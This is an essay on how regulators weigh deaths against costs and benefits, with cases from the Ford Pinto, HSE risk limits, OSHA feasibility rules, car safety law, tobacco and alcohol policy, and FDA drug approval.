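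Even in the corrected story, Ford sold a car with a badly protected fuel tank, but the memo doesn't show how the company decided to do so.

The calculation can also be criticized on its own terms. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits would have exceeded the costs at any value above about $690,000 a death. American transport officials now use $14.2 million, which is equivalent to about $2 million in 1973 because prices have risen roughly sevenfold since then. At that value, the benefits come to more than $370 million, well above the cost of the change. Higher incomes explain part of the increase in the value placed on a death, but a regulator who used the modern approach would have been much harder to persuade that the change wasn't worthwhile.

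The economist Milton Friedman defended putting a price on risk in a filmed exchange about the Ford Pinto. Oxford University Press' *Cost-benefit analysis* lists the exchange for students next to the memo. Friedman asked a critic of Ford whether the company should have spent any sum, however large, to save one life. He argued that anyone who says no accepts putting a price on a life and is only disputing the amount. He thought buyers should be free to choose a cheaper, riskier car if they knew the risk.

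Friedman was right that no company or government can spend without limit on one danger, since that money would be unavailable for other needs. But the value put on a life was a large part of the Pinto dispute, and using $2 million instead of $200,000 is enough to reverse the decision. His argument about choice is also weaker for passengers, who did not buy the car, and for buyers who did not know about the danger from the fuel tank.

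### Limits on risk

Putting a price on a death does not by itself limit how dangerous an activity can be. If the benefits are large enough, an activity that kills one in ten of the people who do it will pass a cost-benefit analysis. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, gives this as a reason for adding an upper limit on risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides yearly risks of death into three regions.

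| Yearly risk to an individual | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits", barring exceptional reasons |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable; HSE does not usually ask for more |

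The stricter limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, applies to people who have a risk imposed on them for the wider good of society. Deaths on American roads slightly exceeded that rate in 2025, at about one American in 9,300, although most road users choose some of their risk. The risk is more clearly imposed on pedestrians and others outside vehicles, whose deaths amounted to about one American in 40,000 in 2024.

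HSE describes these numbers as guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". It derived those limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries have much lower risks. In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. HSE supports the one-in-a-million line partly by comparing it with risks that people already accept, such as those from using gas and electricity.

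Most dangerous work therefore falls in the middle region, where the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures are not reasonably practicable. This test still uses a price, which British officials call the value of preventing a fatality, but it gives extra weight to safety. Suppose the value is £2 million and a guard rail would cost £3 million for each death it prevents. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the rail. Under the British approach, the operator can refuse to install it only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and £3 million against £2 million probably is not. HSE also starts by expecting every operator to follow established good practice, whatever the risk estimate, so many decisions don't require this calculation.

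Public concern can make regulation stricter or looser than the numbers alone would justify, but in practice it usually makes it stricter. HSE treats an accident that would kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its chance is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year, even when the risk to each neighbour is small. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing companies that run adventure activities for the young. The historic risk of death was low, and officials normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants, but the public expected a very high standard of care from people in charge of children.

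### Laws that require all feasible reduction

Some American laws exclude the monetary value of a death from regulators' decisions. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA, the workplace regulator, to set limits on toxic substances so that, "to the extent feasible", no employee suffers serious harm to health over a working life. In 1981 the Supreme Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and held that OSHA need not weigh costs against benefits.

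OSHA instead considers what the industry could achieve and afford. A rule can require technology that is not yet in general use, as long as firms could reasonably develop it in time. The courts allow a rule that bankrupts some firms but not one that threatens the industry as a whole. OSHA's rule of thumb is that an industry can bear costs below 1 percent of its revenue. Before setting a rule, OSHA must show that the risk is significant, because the Supreme Court has ruled that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk.

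The cotton dust rule that the court upheld in 1981 based its limits on what the industry could achieve. The dust causes brown lung disease, and about 35,000 current and former mill workers had the most severe grade. OSHA set a general limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It knew that some workers would still fall ill, but rejected a limit of 100 because the industry didn't have the technology to meet it. It allowed 750 for weaving because even massive spending would not have brought the dust below that level.

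Under this approach, OSHA set a limit of 5 micrograms for the carcinogen hexavalent chromium in 2006. *Equity and Feasibility Regulation* (Waisman, 2016) reports that, on plausible assumptions, the best limit by cost-benefit analysis was 10. OSHA's limit cut a worker's yearly risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521, which is worth about $4,370 to each worker at the $6.8 million that OSHA then used for a statistical life. The rule cost $112 million in total, which exceeds the value of the protection if fewer than about 25,600 workers benefit. But the cost was likely to fall on millions of consumers, at less than $100 each, and Waisman thinks it fair to ask each of them for that sum to give a worker something worth more than $4,000. HSE's limits also support OSHA's choice, because it brought the risk from above HSE's ceiling for workers to below it.

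OSHA rejected a lower limit of 1 microgram because compliance would have cost electroplating firms 65 percent of their profits, though only 2.7 percent of their revenue.

The legal scholar Gregory Keating gives the fullest defence of such laws in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018). He argues that people need a working body to pursue almost anything else they value, so avoiding serious injury has priority over ordinary gains. In his view, paying a few cents more for a shirt is not comparable to having ruined lungs, even when the cents are added up across millions of shoppers. Losing the whole industry would be comparable, because its workers would lose their livelihoods and the public would lose products it can't readily do without. If a significant risk were enough to close the cotton mills, fairness would also require closing every other major industry that can't remove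 its own significant risks. Keating therefore concludes that precautions should stop at the point where going further would cripple the activity.

He was answering two other law professors, Masur and Posner, whose *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010) concluded that the approach leads to both too much regulation and too little, and has no moral justification. It allows a rule that barely reduces a risk but costs consumers a great deal, as long as the plants stay open. It also lets an industry keep operating when it does more harm than good and could become safe only by closing. In a Volokh Conspiracy post, also titled *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Posner added that the method should please neither supporters nor opponents of regulation.

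Driesen objects that Masur and Posner define "too much" and "too little" by the cost-benefit test in dispute. His example is a rule that costs a television industry $10 million and prevents one death from cancer. If the makers sell a million sets and charge $10 more for each, he would adopt the rule. If the rule put 10,000 people out of work, he thinks a regulator could reasonably decline. This is a good defence of a single rule but a less convincing one of hundreds, because the same households pay for all of them, and a hundred charges of $10 come to $1,000. Requiring a risk to be significant removes the most wasteful cases, but regulators can't use that requirement to work out which of the remaining rules would save the most lives for the money.

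The objection that this approach regulates too little is harder to answer. Keating concedes that the harm of closing an industry depends on how easily its workers can find other jobs, which OSHA does not ask. Waisman defends stopping at the point of feasibility only where the industry is still beneficial, all things considered. The feasibility test assumes that it is, so somebody has to judge that separately. A regulator who applied the test to cigarettes could order filters, warnings and lower doses of nicotine, but could not order any measure that would put the manufacturers out of business.

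## Why are cars, tobacco and alcohol still legal?

Congress imposed much the same restriction in 2009, when it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over cigarettes but forbade the agency to ban them. American car safety law is also based on the assumption that cars will stay on sale. The United States did ban alcohol, for almost fourteen years, but then repealed the ban.

### Cars and the Safety Act of 1966

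No regulator ever had to approve the car. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 8,000 registered vehicles and 36 road deaths in the United States in 1900, the first year it covers. In 1966 there were 94 million vehicles and 50,894 deaths. By then, Americans had arranged their homes, jobs and shops around driving. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September to make cars safer, and did not consider banning them.

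The act's stated purpose, as reproduced in United States Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2010), is to reduce traffic accidents and the deaths and injuries they cause. The government sets minimum performance standards, and manufacturers must certify that every new vehicle meets them. If a vehicle already on the road turns out to have a safety defect, the manufacturer must tell the owners and fix the defect, usually through a recall. For both duties, safety means protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when an accident happens.

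The act sets no numerical threshold for an "unreasonable" risk, so the courts had to work out what the word meant. In 1977 General Motors argued that a faulty carburettor, which could start an engine fire, might not pose an unreasonable risk. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the argument, taking what it called a "commonsense" approach. A lower court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, wrote in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) that courts should presume the risk is unreasonable whenever a defect involves a loss of control.

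These rulings concern cars that fail to work as they should. A car that works properly has no defect, even if it kills a pedestrian at 40 mph. The test can get a bad carburettor off the road, but applying it never requires deciding whether driving is worth the deaths it causes.

Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s, so NHTSA's rules for 1974 models led manufacturers to fit an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and within about a year Congress had forbidden the agency to require interlocks and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds. Legislators had good reason to think the interlock would save lives, but they chose to spare drivers the annoyance.

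Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 5.50 in 1966 to 1.19 in 2024, on FHWA's figures. But the rate had been falling for decades before the act, by an average of 3.2 percent a year between 1921 and 1966, compared with 2.6 percent a year between 1966 and 2024. The long decline is therefore poor evidence that the act worked. The timing is slightly better evidence, because the rate had risen by 12 percent in the five years before the act and began to fall again the year after.

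Studies of individual safety features are more informative. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the federal standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. About 40,000 of those were in 2019, when 36,355 people died on the roads. At the 1966 risk per mile, the same amount of driving would have killed about 179,000 people that year. On these figures, the standards explain a little over a quarter of the improvement. Better roads, less drunk driving and faster emergency care probably explain much of the rest. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* notes that an earlier NHTSA study did not measure those factors. Some of the credit that NHTSA gives to seat belts also belongs to the state laws that got people to wear them.

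Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) estimated that the standards produced $17.3 trillion in benefits over the same 52 years, at a cost of roughly $1 trillion. That is a strong case for seat belts and better brakes. It does not show whether cars themselves are worth the deaths they cause, because the calculation assumes the same driving with or without the standards.

### American road deaths and other countries' road deaths

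Every rich country permits cars, but road death rates are several times higher in some than in others. The figures below, in deaths per 100,000 people, come from *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*, in which Naumann, West and colleagues compared the United States with 27 other high-income countries.

| Country | All road deaths, 2013 | All road deaths, 2022 | Pedestrian deaths, 2022 |
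|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.41 | 12.76 | 2.33 |
| South Korea | 10.10 | 5.30 | 1.81 |
| Canada | 5.55 | 4.97 | 0.76 |
| Australia | 5.12 | 4.27 | 0.58 |
| United Kingdom | 2.76 | 2.61 | 0.59 |
| Sweden | 2.72 | 2.17 | 0.24 |
| Median of the 27 other countries | 5.13 | 4.12 | 0.73 |

ITF's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025*, from the transport arm of the OECD, puts the American road death rate in 2024 at nearly six times Sweden's per head of population. Part of the gap exists because Americans drive more than most people. Per kilometre driven, their death rate was about three times Sweden's. If Americans had driven just as far at Sweden's risk per kilometre, roughly 27,000 fewer would have died in a year.

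Sweden may be an unfair comparison, since it is small and has worked at road safety unusually hard. Canada and Australia are large countries with sprawling suburbs, and most of their people depend on cars. At Canada's death rate, the United States would have had about 16,600 road deaths in 2022 instead of 42,514. In a similar comparison using 2019 data, CDC's *Global Road Safety Publications and Resources* estimates that the United States could save more than 20,500 lives a year, about what it would gain by matching the average death rate of 28 other rich countries.

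Some of that gap reflects differences in age, poverty and how far people live from a hospital, rather than policy. But those things change slowly, and South Korea and the United States had almost the same death rate in 2013. Over the next nine years, South Korea's rate fell by nearly half while the American rate rose by more than a fifth. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, points out in Science Norway's *How did the USA go from being a pioneer in road safety* that the United States was once ahead, as one of the first countries to build thousands of kilometres of safe highways.

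Pedestrians have fared worst, with their death rate rising by 50 percent in the United States between 2013 and 2022, while the median change elsewhere was a fall of about a quarter. Naumann and colleagues suggest several causes, including fast multilane roads lined with shops and the growing size of American vehicles. SUVs, vans and pickups made up 79 percent of new sales and leases in 2022, and a pedestrian hit by an SUV or pickup is 50 to 100 percent more likely to die than one hit by a car. American standards have mostly protected the people inside the vehicle. According to The Regulatory Review, features such as belts, air bags and stronger doors saved about 92 percent of the 613,501 lives that NHTSA credited to safety technology between 1960 and 2012.

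Most American road deaths could be avoided without giving up cars. A large share of them result from choices about vehicles, speeds and street design, and other countries have chosen differently while continuing to drive.

### Cigarettes and the drug laws

Some American colonies used tobacco as legal tender, according to LSU Law Center's *The Supreme Court rules that the FDA has no authority to regulate*. For most of the twentieth century the FDA said it had no power over cigarettes, but in 1996 it issued rules to restrict their sale and advertising, especially to minors. It argued that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. Seth Waxman, defending the rules before the U.S. Supreme Court, said the agency had found that nicotine is highly addictive and acts as a sedative, a stimulant and an appetite suppressant.

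The tobacco companies sued and won by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) opens by calling tobacco deaths "one of the most troubling public health problems facing our Nation". She reasoned that the drug law requires any product under the FDA's control to be safe for its intended use. Since the FDA had found cigarettes dangerous, it would have to take them off the market if it had authority over them. But Congress had "foreclosed the removal of tobacco products", as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown and Williamson Tobacco Corporation*. Over 35 years, Congress had passed laws on warning labels and advertising that made sense only if cigarettes stayed on sale. O'Connor concluded that Congress can't have meant to give the FDA authority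 over them.

The FDA had tried to avoid this conclusion by arguing that a ban would do more harm than good. Tens of millions of addicted smokers would go into withdrawal, and smugglers would sell them cigarettes that might be even more dangerous. O'Connor replied that this compared two policies, while the law required the agency to judge the product itself. A drug or device is safe if its therapeutic benefits outweigh its harms, and cigarettes have no significant therapeutic benefits. Justice Stephen Breyer, for the four dissenters, thought the law let the agency consider the harm of a ban and choose a remedy short of one.

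Breyer's reading seems more sensible for protecting health because it uses the right counterfactual. Under the majority's reading, cigarettes fell outside the drug laws because they were too dangerous to meet those laws' safety requirements. The Court found only that Congress had decided to leave cigarettes on the market, and neither side held that the benefits of smoking outweigh the deaths.

Congress made that decision explicit in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) notes that the act gave the FDA the authority it had lacked. The agency can set standards for what cigarettes contain, but only Congress can ban all cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero.

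The act also treats old and new products differently. A cigarette that was on the American market on 15 February 2007 can stay there without authorisation, but a product introduced later needs the FDA's permission. The maker can get it by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to an older one, as a slightly altered cigarette might be. Otherwise the maker must show that selling the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA then has to consider the whole population, including smokers who might switch to the product and non-smokers who might take it up.

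Cigarettes on sale in the US before 2007 never needed FDA authorisation to stay on the market. Almost every e-cigarette arrived later, and few could claim to resemble those older cigarettes, so nearly all of them needed authorisation when the FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes in 2016. By July 2025 the agency had authorised 39 and refused more than a million applications, mostly for flavoured products.

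The stricter test is meant to keep new nicotine products from addicting teenagers who would never have smoked. In 2019, more than a quarter of American high school students said they had vaped in the past month. But e-cigarettes also help some smokers quit. A Cochrane review of medical trials found that 8 to 11 of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes succeed, compared with about 6 in 100 using patches or gum. Since cigarettes are much deadlier, delaying a good substitute can lead to more deaths. Philip Morris had supported the 2009 act, and some of its competitors objected that the act's barriers to new products would protect its large share of the cigarette market.

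### Bans by year of birth

Other governments have tried to end cigarette sales without cutting off people who already smoke. They set a date of birth, and nobody born on or after it can ever legally buy tobacco, so the minimum age effectively rises by one year every year.

Britain has passed such a law but has not yet begun to apply it. The Tobacco and Vapes Bill received royal assent in April 2026 (Partridge, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, 2026). Shops may not sell tobacco, cigarette papers or herbal cigarettes to anyone born in 2009 or later from 1 January 2027 (NHS, *What is the new law on tobacco*, 2024). The oldest people affected turn 18 that day, so no one loses an existing right to buy. Adults also may not buy tobacco for anyone covered by the ban. Vapes will stay legal for adults, but in October 2026 the government extended the ban on sales to under-18s to cover all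 vapes and other nicotine products (Department of Health and Social Care, *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes*, 2026).

The Maldives was the first country to put a generational tobacco ban into effect. Since 1 November 2025, it has barred anyone born on or after 1 January 2007, including tourists, from buying or using tobacco.

In 2022 New Zealand passed a ban with the same birth-date cutoff as Britain's. The law would also have cut the number of tobacco shops by about nine-tenths and removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes. Ait Ouakrim and colleagues, who modelled the package in the journal *Tobacco Control*, expected most of the health gains to come from cutting nicotine, because that would affect people who already smoked. A new government repealed these measures in February 2024, before they took effect. Ministers warned of a black market, and the finance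 minister said that tobacco revenue would help to pay for tax cuts.

A ban by birth year answers the FDA's worry about withdrawal, but it works slowly. People born in 2009 will not reach the ages at which most smoking deaths occur until about 2070. The ban will also give adults different rights depending on their date of birth. In 2050, a 41-year-old born on 31 December 2008 will be able to buy cigarettes legally in Britain, but someone born the next day will not.

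### What Prohibition did

Alcohol never had to pass a safety test either. American brewers and distillers need licences, pay special taxes and must print a health warning on the label, but they don't have to show that drinking does more good than harm. Unlike cars and cigarettes, alcohol was once banned nationwide. The Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution outlawed making, selling and transporting it from January 1920, although drinking it remained legal. The Twenty-first Amendment ended the ban in December 1933.

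Nobody kept sales records of illegal drink during Prohibition, so economists have to estimate consumption from its effects. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness and hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis. They estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent over the next several years as illegal suppliers organised themselves. Consumption stayed at about that level just after repeal and took roughly another decade to recover fully.

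The effect on deaths was smaller. Cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that heavy drinking often causes, had become much less common before 1920, so simply comparing the years before and after would give Prohibition too much credit. After allowing for this, Angela Dills and Miron concluded in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (2004) that the national ban reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 percent. Cirrhosis killed roughly 9,000 Americans a year at the time, so the ban saved perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 lives a year.

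Drinking during pregnancy may have killed more. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) compared counties that allowed alcohol after 1933 with the many that stayed dry. Infant deaths rose in counties that allowed alcohol, and also in dry counties next to them, where people could easily drive to buy it. The paper attributed 13,665 additional infant deaths between 1934 and 1939 to repeal, or almost 2,300 a year. This estimate assumes that wet and dry counties would otherwise have followed the same trend during the Depression, when much else was changing.

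The ban also killed people. The government made manufacturers add poison to industrial alcohol to stop people drinking it. Bootleggers stole it and sold it anyway, and the science writer Deborah Blum cites estimates of at least 10,000 deaths, although nobody counted them properly. The murder rate also rose during the 1920s and fell after repeal, which many people attribute to gangs fighting over the trade. Miron's work supports that explanation. But in *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?* (2011), Emily Owens compared states that went dry at different times and found no overall rise in murders when a state banned alcohol. She thought changes in the population explained most of the national trend.

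Whether Prohibition saved lives on balance depends on its effect on the murder rate, which is disputed. In a country of about 120 million, one additional murder per 100,000 people would have meant 1,200 more deaths a year, enough to cancel most or all of the reduction in cirrhosis deaths. If Owens is right, Prohibition probably prevented more deaths than it caused. It still made criminals of people who sold alcohol to willing adults, corrupted many police forces and deprived the government of a major source of tax revenue.

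The repeal of Prohibition is the closest any of these products has come to a deliberate decision that its benefits justify the deaths it causes. Voters had lived both with and without legal alcohol, and they elected delegates to state conventions that chose to bring it back. But the ban they were judging was badly enforced, and during the Depression the promise of jobs and tax revenue mattered a great deal. Many people voted for repeal because they wanted to end lawlessness, and had not necessarily concluded that the benefits of drinking justified the deaths.

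### Scotland's minimum price

A government can also reduce drinking without a ban. On 1 May 2018 Scotland made it illegal to sell alcohol for less than 50 pence a unit, where a unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol. A three-litre bottle of strong cider at 7.5 percent contains 22.5 units, so it could no longer sell for less than £11.25. The rule hardly affected pubs, where drinks already cost more than 50 pence a unit. It targeted the cheap cider and spirits that the heaviest drinkers tend to buy.

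Public Health Scotland, the national health agency, found that alcohol sales were about 3 percent lower than it would have expected without the minimum price. Grant Wyper and colleagues published the main study of deaths in *The Lancet* in 2023. They used England, which had no minimum price, to estimate what would have happened in Scotland without one. Over the 32 months to the end of 2020, deaths from causes wholly due to alcohol were 13.4 percent lower than that estimate (range 8.3 to 18.4 percent), or about 156 fewer deaths a year. Hospital admissions were about 4 percent lower, but the range included no effect. Deaths fell most among men and people in poorer areas.

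Critics point out that the number of Scots dying from alcohol has risen since, from 1,020 in 2019 to 1,277 in 2023. Alcohol deaths also rose steeply in England during the pandemic, so the count alone doesn't show whether the minimum price worked. A better criticism is that dependent drinkers, the people most at risk, showed little sign of drinking less when researchers interviewed them, and some cut back on food or heating to afford alcohol. The fall in deaths attributed to the minimum price may therefore have come mainly from heavy drinkers who were not yet dependent. Inflation also reduced the real value of the 50-pence minimum, and Scotland raised it to 65 pence in September 2024.

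### Consent, pleasure and the cost of a ban

The argument that adults have accepted the risk, often used to defend legal tobacco and alcohol, is weak for tobacco because a choice made at 16 is a poor basis for treating a death at 60 as voluntary. According to the U.S. Surgeon General, nearly nine in ten adults who smoke daily tried their first cigarette by the age of 18, and nicotine makes it hard to quit later. In a CDC survey for 2022, just over half of American smokers had tried to quit in the past year, and fewer than one in ten had succeeded. Still, addiction does not remove choice altogether, since many smokers eventually quit and the country now has more former smokers than smokers.

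Consent is a better defence of alcohol, since most drinkers are not dependent and can stop if they want to. But the passengers and pedestrians killed by drunk drivers did not consent, and neither did the children of violent drinkers. Bystanders are easier to protect from smoking without a ban, because the law can require people to smoke outside offices, restaurants and bars. Cars are the hardest case, since pedestrians can't realistically avoid traffic. Protecting them requires slower vehicles, safer designs and separate space to walk.

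Pleasure is harder to judge, but the FDA has tried to put a figure on it. When it proposed to extend its tobacco rules in 2014, its economists reduced the estimated health benefits by about 70 percent to account for the enjoyment people would lose by quitting. Nine economists, including Frank Chaloupka, Kenneth Warner and Daron Acemoglu, objected to an earlier version of the method. They argued that most smokers started before adulthood and regret it, so the apparent pleasure is largely relief from a craving that the product created. The FDA left the reduction out of the final rule.

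The economists were right that a 70 percent discount is far too large for people who are trying to quit, but the right figure isn't necessarily zero for everyone. Some people smoke an occasional cigar and never want to stop, and many enjoy a drink with friends. If a government gave no weight to enjoyment, it would also have reason to ban dangerous pastimes such as mountaineering.

The strongest argument for keeping these products legal is the harm that a ban would do, and there is recent evidence of this from South Africa, which stopped all tobacco sales for almost five months during its 2020 pandemic lockdown. In online surveys by economists at the University of Cape Town, about nine in ten of the smokers who had not quit said they had kept buying cigarettes, at more than twice the old price. The surveys relied on volunteers, however, and the ban was sudden and temporary. A gradual ban might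 work better. Robert Proctor, a Stanford historian who wants to abolish cigarettes, thinks Prohibition is a misleading comparison. He thinks it failed because most drinkers like drinking, whereas most smokers wish they didn't smoke.

Even if a ban would fail, governments can prevent many deaths without one. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2014 that efforts to reduce smoking had prevented eight million early deaths in the United States since 1964, and that the people saved had gained almost 20 years of life on average. Smoking killed 17.7 million Americans over the same period. NHTSA estimates that minimum drinking age laws saved about 32,000 lives on the roads between 1975 and 2017. The harm a ban would do is a reason to keep these products legal, but it doesn't justify leaving cheaper and easier measures untried.

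A strict rule can be hard to distinguish from a ban. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a limit of 0.7 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, which would remove about 95 percent of the nicotine from a typical cigarette. Using a model, the agency predicted 1.8 million fewer tobacco deaths by 2060. The proposal complies with the letter of the 2009 act because the limit is above zero. But a cigarette that can't sustain an addiction is very different from what smokers buy now, and some of them would turn to smugglers for the old kind, as they would under a ban.

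## How are medicines and vaccines judged when some patients will die of them?

Before a company may sell a new drug, American law requires it to give the FDA substantial evidence that the drug works and to show that its benefits outweigh its risks, as FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains. Cigarettes could never have met this standard, but a drug can meet it even if its risks include death. Some cancer drugs, for example, kill a small share of the patients who take them.

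The makers of cars, whisky and long-established cigarettes have never had to show that their customers will be better off.

### From the first trial to withdrawal

Companies usually test a drug on people in three phases. They first give it to a few dozen volunteers to find a tolerable dose, then to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In the third phase, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to receive either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment. Results from the patients who don't get the new drug show what would have happened without it, which analysts of air bags and nuclear plants had to estimate.

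Even a large trial can miss a rare cause of death. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a company would have to give it to about 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such death, and few trials are anywhere near that size. A single death could also easily look like a coincidence.

The FDA then weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a stated use and a stated group of patients. If the benefits outweigh the risks for people with severe disease but not for those with a mild form, the agency may approve the drug only for the first group. It can also require further studies, a programme that controls who may prescribe the drug, or a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. The label does not fully control how a drug is used, because American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other uses.

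After a product goes on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harms. These reports can point to a possible harm but can't show how common it is. The National Academies' *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision* cites research in which the American reporting system for vaccines had received reports of 4 percent of the adverse events that followed one vaccine and 68 percent of those that followed another. To estimate the true rate, researchers have to compare the medical records of people who did and did not take the product. If the results are bad, the FDA can change the label or revoke the product's approval, although manufacturers often withdraw the product first.

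### How the FDA treats uncertainty

For each new drug, the FDA's reviewers fill in a table covering the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each topic, they record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. They then write an overall judgement. The method is qualitative, so the reviewers don't put a monetary value on a death, as the transport department does, or apply a limit on tolerable risk, as Britain's HSE does.

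The decision depends heavily on how serious the disease is and what else can treat it. The FDA accepts more risk when patients have no good alternative, and less when the drug is for healthy people who want to prevent an illness. It also accepts more uncertainty when a disease is serious and has few treatments. It may accept smaller trials, or grant accelerated approval, which usually means relying on an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, while the company gathers better evidence. It could refuse a drug with the same gaps in its evidence if the disease were mild and other drugs already treated it.

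This is reasonable, because someone with a fatal disease loses more by waiting. But it also means the agency often knows least about the drugs it approves for the sickest people.

The FDA says it may refuse to approve a drug if the expected harm to the intended patients as a group outweighs the benefit, even if some of them would knowingly take the risk. It is more likely to refuse when doctors can't predict who will benefit and the harm is irreversible. The agency also considers risks to people other than the patient, such as the risk that a relative will take a patient's opioid painkillers.

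### The two errors

A regulator can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good, or by delaying or refusing one that would have done more good than harm. If it demands stronger evidence, it will approve fewer harmful drugs but delay or refuse more beneficial ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but collecting it takes time, and some patients will die while they wait for the drug.

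Suppose the FDA must decide whether to approve a drug now or test it for another year. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the drug will prevent 1,000 deaths a year and cause 50, and a 20 percent chance that it will prevent none and cause 500. Approving it now would save an expected 660 lives in the first year (0.8 × 950 − 0.2 × 500). Another year of testing would lose those 660 lives, but if it settled the question, it would prevent an expected 100 deaths in each later year that a bad drug would have stayed on sale (0.2 × 500). The delay is therefore worthwhile only if a bad drug would have stayed on sale for more than about six and a half years after the first. This makes waiting harder to justify when a regulator can detect harm quickly after approval.

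The victims of a bad approval can often be identified. When a patient dies of a disease while a useful drug for it is under review, nobody can know whether the drug would have saved that person. Economists such as Milton Friedman argued that this makes regulators too cautious, because a bad approval can ruin an official's career and an unnecessary delay rarely does.

The FDA also faces pressure to approve drugs faster. Drug companies lose money when the agency delays a product, and patients can draw public attention. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and over the next few years the agency created quicker routes to approval.

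### Peltzman's estimate

In 1962, Congress began requiring proof that a drug works, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The problem with thalidomide was its safety, and an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had already kept it off the American market under the older law, which required evidence only of safety.

In 1973 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to measure the losses caused by the new requirement. By his count, companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, but 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the same university, Peltzman compared his estimate of what consumers had gained from the removal of ineffective drugs with the value of the effective drugs that never reached them.

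Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) lists the results. Ineffective drugs were no rarer than before, weaker competition cost buyers an extra $50 million a year, and the net cost was $300 million to $400 million a year. The magazine describes this last figure as the cost of preventable sickness and death, but Peltzman derived the value of the missing drugs from what people were willing to spend on new ones, so the figure can't be converted into a number of deaths.

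Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate the causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly in the 1960s. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over that decade and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that regulation reduced innovation, but that much of the decline had other causes.

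Peltzman's finding about ineffective drugs is harder to defend. He inferred it largely from buying patterns, reasoning that doctors would gradually stop prescribing a drug that didn't work. But doctors can't easily tell whether a drug works, because many patients get better anyway. The 1962 law also made the FDA review the drugs it had cleared since 1938, and by 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. If nearly a third of those products did nothing for the conditions on their labels, removing them did more good than Peltzman estimated.

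A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website says policy experts' response to such calculations was "exceedingly chilly", but others kept attempting them. In a 1985 paper for the Cato Institute, Dale Gieringer reported that developing a drug cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. He estimated that the FDA, by being stricter than foreign regulators, prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties a decade, while its delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths. The high figure depends on a few important drugs, including beta blockers for heart patients, and on the assumption that doctors would have adopted them quickly.

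Better evidence came after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the years of life lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 56,000. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. Hurried decisions therefore did some harm, but on Philipson's figures the faster reviews saved more than twice as many years of life as were lost.

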